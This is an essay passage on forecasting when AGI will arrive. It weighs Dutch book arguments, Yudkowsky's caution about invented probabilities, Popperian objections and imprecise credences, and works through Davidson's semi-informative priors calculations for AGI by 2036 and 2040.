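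The obvious objection to the betting argument is that people can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that someone with inconsistent credences might instead be guaranteed a gain, if a bookmaker took the other side of each bet. Premise 1 also has problems. Goldbach's conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so a mathematician who has to price a ticket on it can avoid a certain loss only by choosing $0 or $100, even though her evidence supports something in between. Peter might pay less than $60 for his ticket because he expects money to matter less once AGI exists. The argument also needs what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, that a fair price for two bets together is the sum of their separate prices. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the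 whole strategy of judging beliefs by the losing choices they lead to.

A defender can answer most of this by treating the lost money as a symptom of a fault in the credences, which Ramsey and de Finetti both considered a kind of inconsistency. Peter has valued a guaranteed $100 at $110, which is a mistake even if nobody ever bets against him.

This answer still assumes that Peter has a number for each belief. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay by a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper, challenges that assumption by examining Cox's theorem, another standard argument for probabilities. The theorem shows that any measure of belief must behave like a probability if it meets three conditions, the first being that every belief has a single real number. The essay points out that no law of nature requires this. Its author uses decision theory for poker but makes important decisions by talking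 to people, brainstorming and taking advice.

The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and their choices imply something about how probable they think AGI is. Suppose Joan is considering a long training course that will repay four times its cost if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040 and nothing if it does. The course is a good investment if the chance of AGI by 2040 is below 75 percent, so if she enrols, she is acting as if it is, even if she never states a number. But Peter, who puts the chance at 60 percent, should enrol too. Since the choice only rules out some numbers, the essay is right that nothing forces Joan to have exactly one.

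### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, accepts the betting argument but advises against making up probabilities. His case in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008) comes to this:

1. Most people are badly calibrated. If they translate a feeling into "one in a thousand", such events won't happen about once in a thousand times.
2. The feeling itself may guide action better than the number does.
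3. A number gives weak reasoning an air of authority.
4. So people should usually not produce numbers by non-numerical means.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with a baseball player, who catches the ball more reliably by instinct than by estimating where it will land. The player is still subject to the laws of probability. If he had to choose between winning $10,000 when the ball lands in a certain square and winning it when a die shows six, inconsistent answers would expose him to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Yudkowsky objects only to invented figures. He thinks the mathematics of probability governs all reasoning under uncertainty, much as physics governs the ball, but that applying it usually takes too much computation.

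Yudkowsky's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the world. Several papers had argued that it couldn't possibly do so. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did, which makes the overall risk at least one in a million. Yudkowsky would have accepted the reasoning without the figures, since the papers might have been wrong. But he thought the figures created the illusion that another physics paper could lower the risk, when no paper can rule out the possibility that it is itself mistaken. He would rather have debated whether, as a general rule, to ban physics experiments when the arguments for their safety fall short of certainty.

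Yudkowsky then admits that his own attitudes don't fit together. A lottery machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider does. But he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He says he isn't sure what to do about this, but he refuses to adjust one attitude just to match the other. He says that would be like scribbling on two conflicting maps until they agree.

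This admission is also the best evidence against Yudkowsky's advice, because the conflict shows up only in the numbers, as it did with the optimist in Hickman's example. He grants that numbers can expose inconsistencies, but replies that they don't show how to fix them. That is true of his example, where he can't tell from the figures whether to worry more about the collider or to trust his own judgement more.

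What counts as a numerical procedure is also unclear. Counting 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses clearly qualifies. Laplace's rule calculates 50 percent for the untossed coin, but it relies on an assumption about bias that no data support. Davidson's estimates for AGI combine counts and judgements. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten numbers to get 0.4 percent, but Yudkowsky was unimpressed when the conference speaker multiplied two. Yet he also thinks any numerical basis is likely to be better than a vague feeling. His rule is most useful for asking where each input came from, and few published estimates of AGI's arrival would satisfy it at every step.

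The premise about calibration is a factual claim that isn't true of everyone. Karnofsky reports that most people start out badly overconfident but become calibrated fairly quickly with training. Alexander points to professional forecasters whose 17 percent would be less accurate if rounded to 20. If an invented number is reliably more accurate than the numbers near it, it contains information. But forecasters get that good by practising on questions that resolve soon enough for them to learn from the results. Nobody has had such practice with questions like whether AGI will arrive by 2040, so Yudkowsky's warning applies more strongly to Joan and Peter than to people who forecast elections.

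### Nobody can predict what people will discover

Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. Deutsch, one of Popper's best-known followers, calls claims about the results of future discoveries prophecy. Some recent critics of AI timelines have used the argument against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Applied to Joan and Peter, it goes like this:

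1. Building AGI will take ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Anyone who could predict those ideas would already have them.
3. So nobody can predict them.
4. So nobody can give a meaningful probability that AGI will arrive by 2040.

The first three steps are sound if AGI does need new ideas, but the fourth doesn't follow. Suppose a burglar is trying to open a safe with a three-digit combination, and she tries the 1,000 possibilities in random order at 100 an hour. She can't predict the right combination without already knowing it, so the second step is true of her, but she still has a 50 percent chance of opening the safe within five hours. Similarly, mathematicians can't describe a proof that nobody has found, but AI Impacts could still estimate how often they resolve open conjectures.

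A Popperian can reply that the burglar knows how many combinations there are and how fast she works, whereas nobody knows how many ideas AGI needs or how long it takes to find one. New knowledge can also change the search itself, as when researchers build a tool that speeds up their own work, so past rates of discovery may not last. Both points are correct, but they concern how little evidence there is, which is also a problem for the untossed coin. Neither is a logical reason why a discovery's date can't have a probability when its content is unknown.

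If there were such a reason, it would rule out pessimistic forecasts too. Nobody could say that AGI is unlikely to arrive next week, and Deutsch could not say, as he did at Cambridge, that he saw no sign it was imminent. He might answer that he was only describing the present state of knowledge, in which nobody can explain how people create new explanations. But this gap in knowledge is a good reason to think AGI is unlikely in the near future, so it is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

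The first step is also open to doubt. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging and refining the systems of 2026, its timing depends mainly on chips, money and engineering. Popper did not object to predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as "if spending grows at this rate, developers will have this much computing power by 2030."

His argument is a much stronger objection to confidently naming a year. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, a trend line from past systems can't show when someone will have it. Anyone who gives much weight to that possibility should spread their probability over many decades.

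### Thin evidence calls for a range

John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. If a coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50 percent. The probability is the same after 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, but the evidence has more weight.

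The philosopher James Joyce is among those who think a single number hides this difference. He argues that evidence is rarely rich enough to justify an exact credence, and that a person's opinion is often better represented by a whole set of probabilities. The argument for such imprecise probabilities can be put in three steps:

1. A credence should be no more exact than the evidence behind it.
2. The evidence about the untossed coin doesn't show whether it favours heads, favours tails or is fair.
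3. So a credence that it will land heads should cover a range.

A small change to Laplace's rule produces such ranges. Laplace added one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real tosses. A method based on the work of the statistician Peter Walley allows the two imaginary tosses to be divided between heads and tails in any proportion, so after h heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads ranges from h / (n + 2) to (h + 2) / (n + 2).

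| | Coin tossed 10,000 times | Coin never tossed |
|---|---|---|
| One number, before the extra toss | 50% | 50% |
| One number, after a head | 50.005% | 66.7% |
| Range, before the extra toss | 49.99% to 50.01% | 0% to 100% |
| Range, after a head | 49.995% to 50.015% | 33.3% to 100% |

The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational people never have ranges, because ranges permit foolish sequences of bets. Suppose someone's range for heads on the untossed coin is 10 to 90 percent, and she gets two offers, one right after the other. With bet A, she wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads. With bet B, she wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees her $5. If her probability of heads is p, the bets have these expected values in dollars:

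A: 15 − 25p

B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. Every exact value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so anyone with an exact credence who wants the money will take at least one bet. For someone whose credence is a range of 10 to 90 percent, each bet's expected value could be anywhere from −$7.50 to $12.50. She may therefore refuse both because each could be a bad bet, giving up the $5 she would be guaranteed by taking both. She could avoid this by betting on the midpoint of her range, much as Karnofsky settled on 50 percent for self-driving cars, but then it is hard to see what purpose the range serves.

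Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend one rule for this, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she knows from the start that both offers are coming, refusing both gives her nothing, taking only one could be worth −$7.50, and taking both is worth $5 for certain, so under this rule she takes both. If she doesn't know about B when she refuses A, she can miss the $5, but not knowingly.

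This seems a good answer to Elga's example, but the rule is extremely cautious. With a range of 0 to 100 percent, she would have to turn down a bet on the untossed coin that would either win her a million dollars or lose her one dollar.

Roger White, another philosopher, raised a different problem for ranges. In his example, you have no idea whether a claim is true, but a friend knows. She takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. The coin has now landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you should have the same credence in both. But before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50 percent, while your credence in the claim was a range from 0 to 100 percent. Either seeing the toss gives you a precise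 credence in a claim you know nothing about, or it replaces your 50 percent credence in heads with a range, even though you know the coin is fair.

Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle*, argues that the paradox disappears if we think about frequencies, and that the puzzle then favours suspending judgement. Half of all tosses land heads. But if the claim is true, every toss that lands claim side up is heads, and if it is false, none is. So the 50 percent no longer applies once you have seen which side is up, and although it feels odd, it is reasonable to widen your credence in heads to match your ignorance about the claim.

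Ranges are also partly made up. The 10 and the 90 in Elga's example are as exact as a single estimate of 50 percent, and nothing about an untossed coin supports them over 15 and 85. To avoid choosing endpoints, one could include every possible starting opinion about the coin's bias, but the range would then stay at 0 to 100 percent however many times the coin was tossed. Walley's method narrows the range only because it limits the imaginary tosses to two, and that limit doesn't come from data about the coin.

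Exact credences can also represent weight. Someone who gives both coins a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss will still differ in her other credences about them. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the much-tossed coin lands heads ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000, while for the untossed coin it is 1 in 11. And as Carr (2020) notes, exact credences have well-understood rules for how they should fit together, respond to evidence and influence preferences.

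The choice between a number and a range matters less to Joan and Peter than to philosophers. Someone who found both of their estimates credible might say "5 to 60 percent". She could enrol on the training course without further thought, because it is a good investment at any probability below 75 percent. If the course repaid only one and a half times its cost, the limit would be 33 percent, which is inside her range, and she would have a reason to look for more evidence before deciding.

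### Why ignorance justifies neither 50 percent nor zero

Someone who knows nothing about AI might reason that AGI either arrives by 2040 or doesn't, and give each possibility 50 percent. By the same reasoning, she would give 50 percent to AGI arriving by 2035, which leaves no chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2040. But she would also give 50 percent to its arriving in those five years, since it either does or doesn't. A bookmaker could sell her two tickets for $50 each, one that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and one that pays $100 if it arrives between 2036 and 2040. He could then pay her $50 for a ticket that pays him $100 if it arrives by 2040. If either of her tickets pays out, she owes him the same amount, so she is certain to lose $50.

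The untossed coin gets 50 percent because its two sides are alike as far as anyone knows. "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040" differ, because the second covers every later year and also the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI. Alexander gives 50 percent even to an unknown process that may not be a coin, but in his example he sorts the outcomes into two groups and calls one of them "heads" without revealing which, and that arbitrary label justifies the 50 percent. If he revealed that "heads" meant AGI by 2040, people would use what they know about AGI and would have no reason to stay at 50 percent.

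He also writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50 percent. His point is that nobody is that ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world. Nobody is completely ignorant about the arrival of AGI either. People know that researchers have been trying to build it for seventy years without meeting the strict definition, and they know roughly what the systems of 2026 can do.

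Treating missing data as a probability of zero is the opposite mistake. The untossed coin has never landed heads, but nobody would conclude that it can't. Landing tails 10,000 times in a row would be evidence against heads, but even then Laplace's rule would give heads a 1 in 10,002 chance on the next toss. New evidence also can't raise a probability of zero, because Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the strength of that evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Someone who gave AGI by 2040 no chance would still have to give it none in 2039, even if a system had mastered all but one of the tasks in the definition.

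People often plan as if the probability were zero, though they rarely say it is. A pension fund that leaves AGI out of its forecasts because nobody can calculate the chance is in effect treating that chance as zero. Leaving AGI out may be right if even Peter's 60 percent wouldn't change what the fund does, or if the probability is too low to matter. But the fund would need an argument that one of these is true, and being unable to calculate the chance doesn't show either.

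Some people who feel that something is almost impossible say 1 or 10 percent rather than zero, because they don't trust themselves to be more confident than that. Karnofsky calls these numbers "modesty probabilities" and warns that they can be confusing, since listeners may take them for judgements about the event. If Joan got her 5 percent this way, Peter can learn from it how far she trusts her own judgement, but very little about when AGI will arrive. He could check whether she did by asking what evidence would move her to 2 percent or to 10.

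## A worked estimate that separates possibility from timing

If Joan had calculated her 5 percent by a written rule, Peter could see what evidence would change it. Davidson published such a rule in 2021. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field with a conference at Dartmouth College. Since then, this person has received only a short yearly update on how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability of AGI by 2036 this person could reasonably state at the end of 2020.

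He never meant the answer to reflect everything he knew, and it is now more than five years old, so it is a poor forecast for today. But readers can check each step of his method and replace any input they disagree with. They can also use the method to separate doubt about whether human-built AI is possible from doubt about when it might be built.

### Laplace's rule after 64 years without AGI

The simplest version treats each calendar year as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance of success, p, every year. Laplace's rule of succession, which earlier gave the odds for an untossed coin, starts by assuming that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

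You can derive the rule without calculus. Draw p at random between 0 and 1. Then draw another such number for each year, and call the year a success if its number is lower than p, which gives every year a chance p of succeeding. After n years you have n + 1 random numbers, and all n years have failed exactly when p is the smallest of them. Each number is as likely as any other to be the smallest, so

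P(the first n years all fail) = 1 / (n + 1)

For one more year of failure the figure is 1 / (n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next year fails when the first n have:

P(next year fails, after n failures) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

The chance that the next year succeeds is therefore 1 / (n + 2).

Davidson counted 64 failures by the end of 2020, which gives 2021 a chance of 1/66. If 2021 fails, 2022 has a chance of 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

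65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because every number between 65 and 81 cancels. That leaves about 20 percent for AGI by 2036. (Davidson's printed product has one factor too many, which doesn't change the rounded answer.)

This 20 percent is too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. Before any failures n is 0, so someone using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within a year and a 91 percent chance (10/11) within ten. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The 64 failures correct much of this optimism, but not all of it, because the rule takes no other reason for doubt into account.

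The early forecasts also depend on the length chosen for a trial. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91 to 83 percent, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent. Nothing about AI research makes one of these lengths the right one. Davidson gives an everyday example of the same mistake. Someone who knows only that a building has stood for a month might guess that it will stand for about another month, but most buildings last far longer, and that person had reason to think so before it was built.

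### Starting at 1 in 300

Davidson keeps the one imaginary success in Laplace's rule, which he calls a virtual success, and raises the number of imaginary failures. With 299 of them the first-year chance is 1/300, his central choice, which he based on the reference classes described earlier. After n real failures,

P(success next year) = 1 / (300 + n)

At the end of 2020 this is 1/364. The chance that the next sixteen years all fail is

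363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4.2 percent. Changing one debatable assumption has cut the answer to about a fifth of what it was.

Nobody has good intuitions about a 1 in 300 chance in a single year, but the same cancelling turns it into something easier to judge:

P(the first n years all fail) = 299 / (299 + n)

For n = 100 the formula gives about 75 percent, which leaves the 25 percent chance within a century that Davidson had chosen for his conservative estimate. For n = 299 it gives exactly one half. Working backwards from the 25 percent removes the problem with slicing time, because shorter trials get a smaller chance and the forecast is almost the same whether the trials are years or months.

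Davidson's other two inputs matter less. The number of virtual successes controls how slowly a person lowers her initial estimate as failures accumulate. Suppose she starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure. With one virtual success, her annual chance falls to 1/200. With ten it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one it falls to 1/1100. Davidson found the last two results unreasonable and preferred values between a half and one. At a first-year chance of 1/300, using a half instead of one lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

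The forecast also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy about as much computing power as a human brain may use, gives 4.8 percent. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then gives 0.2 percent. Davidson also weighted the years by technological progress, because a year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year today. The years before 1956 then added up to about 139 modern ones, and the forecast was 3.1 percent.

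The calculation is easy to bring up to date, though Davidson didn't publish the figures that follow. If 2026 ends without AGI in the strict sense, there will have been 70 failures, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6 percent

Nearly all of the drop from 4.2 percent comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The six extra failures lower the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. For the end of 2040, Joan and Peter's date, the result is 14/383, or 3.7 percent.

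### What 64 failures say about possibility

So far, the method assumes that AGI can be built. The probability of failing every year for n years, 299 / (299 + n), shrinks towards zero as n grows, so eventual success is certain under this assumption. To allow for the possibility that AGI can't be built, we need a separate hypothesis on which every attempt fails.

Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that AGI was impossible and a 90 percent chance that it was possible, with a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year if possible. Bayes's rule shows how she should update those probabilities after 64 years without AGI. Davidson made the same kind of update with different numbers.

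1. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures were certain, so their probability is 1.
2. If it is possible, their probability was 299/363, or 0.824.
3. Weighting the two by her opening beliefs gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.824 = 0.841.
4. Impossibility accounts for 0.1 of that 0.841, which is 11.9 percent.

So 64 years of failure raise her doubt from 10 percent to about 12 percent. The next case is someone who starts with the same doubt but uses Laplace's rule.

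1. If AGI is impossible, the probability of 64 failures is again 1.
2. If it is possible, their probability was 1/65, or 0.0154.
3. The weighted total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0154 = 0.114.
4. Impossibility accounts for 0.1 of that 0.114, which is about 88 percent.

Both people began with the same doubt about whether AGI is possible, and both saw the same 64 years pass without it. The first thought that even if AGI is possible, there was an 82 percent chance it would not arrive by 2020, so she has learned very little from its absence. The second was almost sure that AGI, if possible, would arrive long before 2020, so its absence counts heavily against its being possible.

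The table repeats the calculation for four first-year chances. The second and third columns assume that AGI is possible. The last column multiplies the third by the probability that AGI is possible, using the identity that connects the two judgements.

| First-year chance | Success in 16 years, before any failures | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | Doubt about possibility, up from 10% | AGI by 2036, allowing for that doubt |
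|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 88% | 2.4% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 15% | 7.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 11% | 1.3% |

Laplace's rule, in the top row, is by far the most optimistic starting assumption, yet someone who uses it with a 10 percent doubt about possibility ends with a lower forecast than someone who started at 1/300. Even Joan's 1 percent doubt would grow to 40 percent under Laplace's rule, but only to 1.2 percent under the 1/300 assumption.

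When failure raises someone's doubt that high, the mistake is more likely to be in her starting assumption about difficulty. Davidson draws the same lesson from his own version, where a starting doubt of 20 percent rises to 23 percent if the first-year chance is 1/300 and to 67 percent if it is 1/10. He considers such large increases a strong reason to keep the first-year chance below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. He also writes that the 20 percent doubt pushes forecasts for 2036 towards a range of 3 to 10 percent, however high the first-year chance is. This is true for the values in his table, which go up to 1/10, but with Laplace's 1/2 the forecast would be about 1 percent.

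A person can also use the failures to compare the assumptions. Suppose she begins with 45 percent on Laplace's rule, 45 percent on the 1/300 version and 10 percent on impossibility. After 64 failures, the same four steps leave about 1 percent on Laplace's rule, 78 percent on the 1/300 version and 21 percent on impossibility, so she has mostly learned that AGI is not easy to build.

Failure does become strong evidence of impossibility if it lasts long enough. With a first-year chance of 1/300, a thousand years without success would raise the probability of impossibility from 10 percent to 33 percent, and almost 2,400 years would raise it to 50 percent. This partly answers a worry Davidson discusses, that his method would give a respectable chance to any crazy project, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Such a project would have started earlier and so would have failed for many more years.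 It would also deserve a lower first-year chance and more initial doubt, since no serious field is working on it and most experts don't think it feasible.

The second and third columns also show that decades of failed attempts to build AGI, a common reason for pessimism about its arriving soon, can't by themselves justify a forecast as low as 1.5 percent. At 1/1000, the failures lower the sixteen-year chance only from 1.6 to 1.5 percent. A sceptic with a forecast that low must already have believed that the work would probably take many centuries, and she needs a reason for that belief.

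### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two others.

In one version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research done on AI, measured in researcher-years. He used percentages, which give each doubling of research the same number of trials, because he had little idea whether AGI needs ten times or a thousand times as much research as people have done so far. He then set the chance per trial so that the forecast for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would be the same as before. AI research has grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11 percent a year over two decades.

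We calculated the effect of this ourselves. Growth of 11 percent a year gives about 2.5 times as many trials per year as growth of 4.3 percent. The 64 years of failure then count as 159 years at the slower rate, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of success is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent, which agrees with Davidson's central value. The forecast less than doubles because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances. The forecast depends on the field's actual growth rate, which ranges from 3 to 21 percent a year in Davidson's sources. Those extremes would give forecasts of 3.2 and 11 percent.

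In the other version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computing became about a hundred billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020. Davidson expected it to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and he considered scenarios in which the largest system by then costs between $100 million and $100 billion. He judged that about five doublings of computing power advance AI as much as one doubling of research, partly because better algorithms had cut the computing needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years. This gave a probability of 11 percent.

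Three other approaches, which gave between 12 and 22 percent, use guesses about biology, such as how much computing a brain does by the age of thirty or how much all nervous systems did during evolution. Davidson averaged all four approaches and settled on 15 percent. This is the least secure of his three central values because it depends on forecasts of prices and spending and, for three of the four approaches, on the assumption that the computing done by brains is a good guide to how much AI would need.

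To get a single answer, he gave 30 percent weight to each of the three ways of counting and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He also put a small weight on a later starting date. He then adjusted the weights for the failures, as in the example with Laplace's rule, and got 8 percent for AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He got his low and high estimates for 2036, the 1 and 18 percent mentioned earlier, by being pessimistic and then optimistic about several inputs at once, so they are not the limits of a statistical confidence interval. He set all the weights by intuition.

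Davidson also calculated that the 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. No system had met the strict definition by then, so someone who accepts all his inputs should replace his forecasts of research and computing with what actually happened, then start from the lower figure.

### What the reviewers objected to

Davidson sent the study to academic reviewers before he published it. Robin Hanson, the economist who compared evolution to picking locks, complained about the presentation. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Hanson (2020) contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions and conclusions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout, where readers have to search for them. The complaint is serious because the study's results depend almost entirely on its assumptions. The version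 that Davidson published three months later opens with a summary of the main inputs and links to a tool where readers can enter their own. But much is still hard to find, including the exchange rate between research and computing.

Another objection is that AI research isn't a series of separate attempts, each with the same chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson discusses this in the study and in his reply to a review by Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tested versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements. When he kept the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, these versions gave lower chances in the early decades and somewhat higher ones later. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred. He concluded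 that a more realistic model would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

That is a good reply as long as nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. The versions Davidson tested assume only that at least one achievement is missing, and allow that it may be the last. If we knew that three independent achievements remained, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance that all three arrive by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, instead of 20 percent. Davidson did this calculation himself and set it aside, because it needs a judgement about the state of AI that he had decided not to make. He also points out that independence is a strong assumption. Even if researchers had already made 997 of 1,000 necessary advances, the calculation would not treat the last three as any easier.

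A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, objects to its most important input, the probability that the "first trial" of AGI succeeds. He doubts that a first trial is a clear enough idea to be given a probability, especially one that governs all later trials, and he calls the result useless. He is right that nothing happened in 1957 that anyone would describe as an attempt at AGI with a 1 in 300 chance. But the number doesn't depend on such an event. It is another way of writing "25 percent within the first century", which is a meaningful claim about how long such projects take, whether or not it is a good one.

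Whether it is a good one depends on the comparison cases. Reviewers proposed several that Davidson hadn't used, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, hard business problems, and the time between the idea of a machine and a working example, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure what first-year chances these would suggest. Immortality and computers would presumably push the estimate in opposite directions. He also thought the method was worth testing on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, to see whether it would have been well calibrated, but he left this for future work.

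### Adding evidence about actual systems

The person in isolation has never seen an AI system or heard what AI researchers expect, though many people would consider these the best evidence. Davidson also warned that his inputs are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. Someone who made the definition slightly more demanding would probably still choose 1/300.

Such evidence can raise or lower the estimate. In 2021 Davidson thought AI systems were nowhere near running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and that this should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. The simplest way to include such a judgement is to count the years it rules out as failures in advance. If somebody is sure that AGI won't arrive before 2030, their estimate of the chance by 2040 falls from 3.7 percent to 11/383, or 2.9 percent. Davidson also thought that expert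 surveys, which gave higher probabilities, should raise the estimate for anyone who trusts them.

We can use Bayes's rule for both kinds. The calendar-year version gives odds of 14 to 369 that AGI arrives by the end of 2040, assuming it can be built. We then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the systems of 2026 are if AGI arrives by 2040 than if it doesn't. The ratios below are illustrations, and nobody has measured the true one.

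| Likelihood ratio | AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 40 | 60% |

Joan's 5 percent needs a ratio of only 1.4, so she must think that the systems of 2026 are almost no evidence about timing, or that their strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out. Peter's 60 percent needs a ratio of 40. Suppose he thinks that if AGI is coming by 2040, there was an 80 percent chance of seeing systems at least as good as today's by now. He must then think that if AGI is not coming by 2040, the chance of seeing them was 2 percent. That is a bold claim, because a method can produce impressive systems and then stall. Someone who kept the 80 percent but raised the 2 percent to 20 would estimate a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2040.

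Peter could also reject the starting point. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the odds before looking at any systems are 14 to 169, and a ratio of 18 would be enough. Or he could start from the version that counts computing power, which gives even higher probabilities. But that version already includes the rapid growth in computing, so if he also cited the progress that more computing produced, he would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

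## How forecasters report possibility, probability and confidence

Joan and Peter state their estimates as numbers, but most people who talk about AGI use words such as "possible" and "likely". Listeners often take these words to mean a very different probability than the speaker intended.

### What people hear in "possible"

When researchers ask people to translate "possible" into a number, the typical answer is about 50 percent. But *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews earlier experiments showing that people often use the word for much less probable things. In a typical experiment, participants see a bar chart of how many hours each laptop battery in a set lasted, then complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours." They most often choose the longest time on the chart, which only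 5 to 10 percent of the batteries reached.

The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" but understand the word to mean something more likely. In a study of climate predictions, participants saw a distribution of sea-level rises and called a rise of 45 centimetres possible, although its frequency was 10 percent. They then put the chance of that rise at 50 percent. Difficulty with numbers doesn't seem to be the cause, because people at every level of numeracy show the same preference for extreme outcomes. "Can" has a similar effect. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) found that people's predictions of what can happen are extreme, but that people believe them to be probable.

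These experiments tested predictions about quantities such as battery life, not AI, but the findings may apply to AI forecasts because an arrival date is also a quantity. Someone who says "it's possible that AGI will arrive in 2029" may mean that 2029 is the earliest year she takes seriously, while her audience thinks she means an even chance. A listener may also take "humans can build AGI" as a forecast, though Joan attaches no date to it.

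Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people who say that a battery will possibly last 3.5 hours mean "up to 3.5 hours", which would make a high probability correct. Only a minority of their participants read predictions as upper or lower limits, and that reading was not associated with higher probability estimates.

Their other experiments show that the effect is limited. Earlier researchers had supplied the word "possible" and let participants choose only the number, so Juanchich and colleagues let people choose both. They showed 114 British residents two charts, one of battery life and one of how much jeans shrink in the wash, and asked them to fill in both blanks in sentences like "It is … that the battery will last for … hours." The researchers discarded more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense. Only about 15 percent of the rest predicted an extreme outcome.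 Most people predicted the most frequent outcome and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar, and only about 4 percent chose "possible". The preference for extremes therefore seems limited to a few words, which people seldom choose on their own for this kind of prediction.

But participants still overestimated, on average giving their chosen outcome a 64 percent chance when its frequency on the chart was about 30 percent. The same thing happened in two further experiments, in which people picked their words from a list. In the second of these, four of the nine people who described battery life with "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" chose an extreme outcome, compared with 1 percent of everyone else, though nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

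Another experiment, with 225 people, suggests a partial remedy. Participants predicted a range for a battery's life and estimated the probability that it would fall within that range. They also estimated how many of the 145 batteries on the chart had fallen within it. The correlation with the chart was 0.85 for the counts but only 0.44 for the probabilities. The chart accompanied the counting question, which may explain some of the difference. A forecaster of AGI has no past cases to count, but she can at least say "5 percent" instead of "possible".

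### Separate scales for likelihood and evidence

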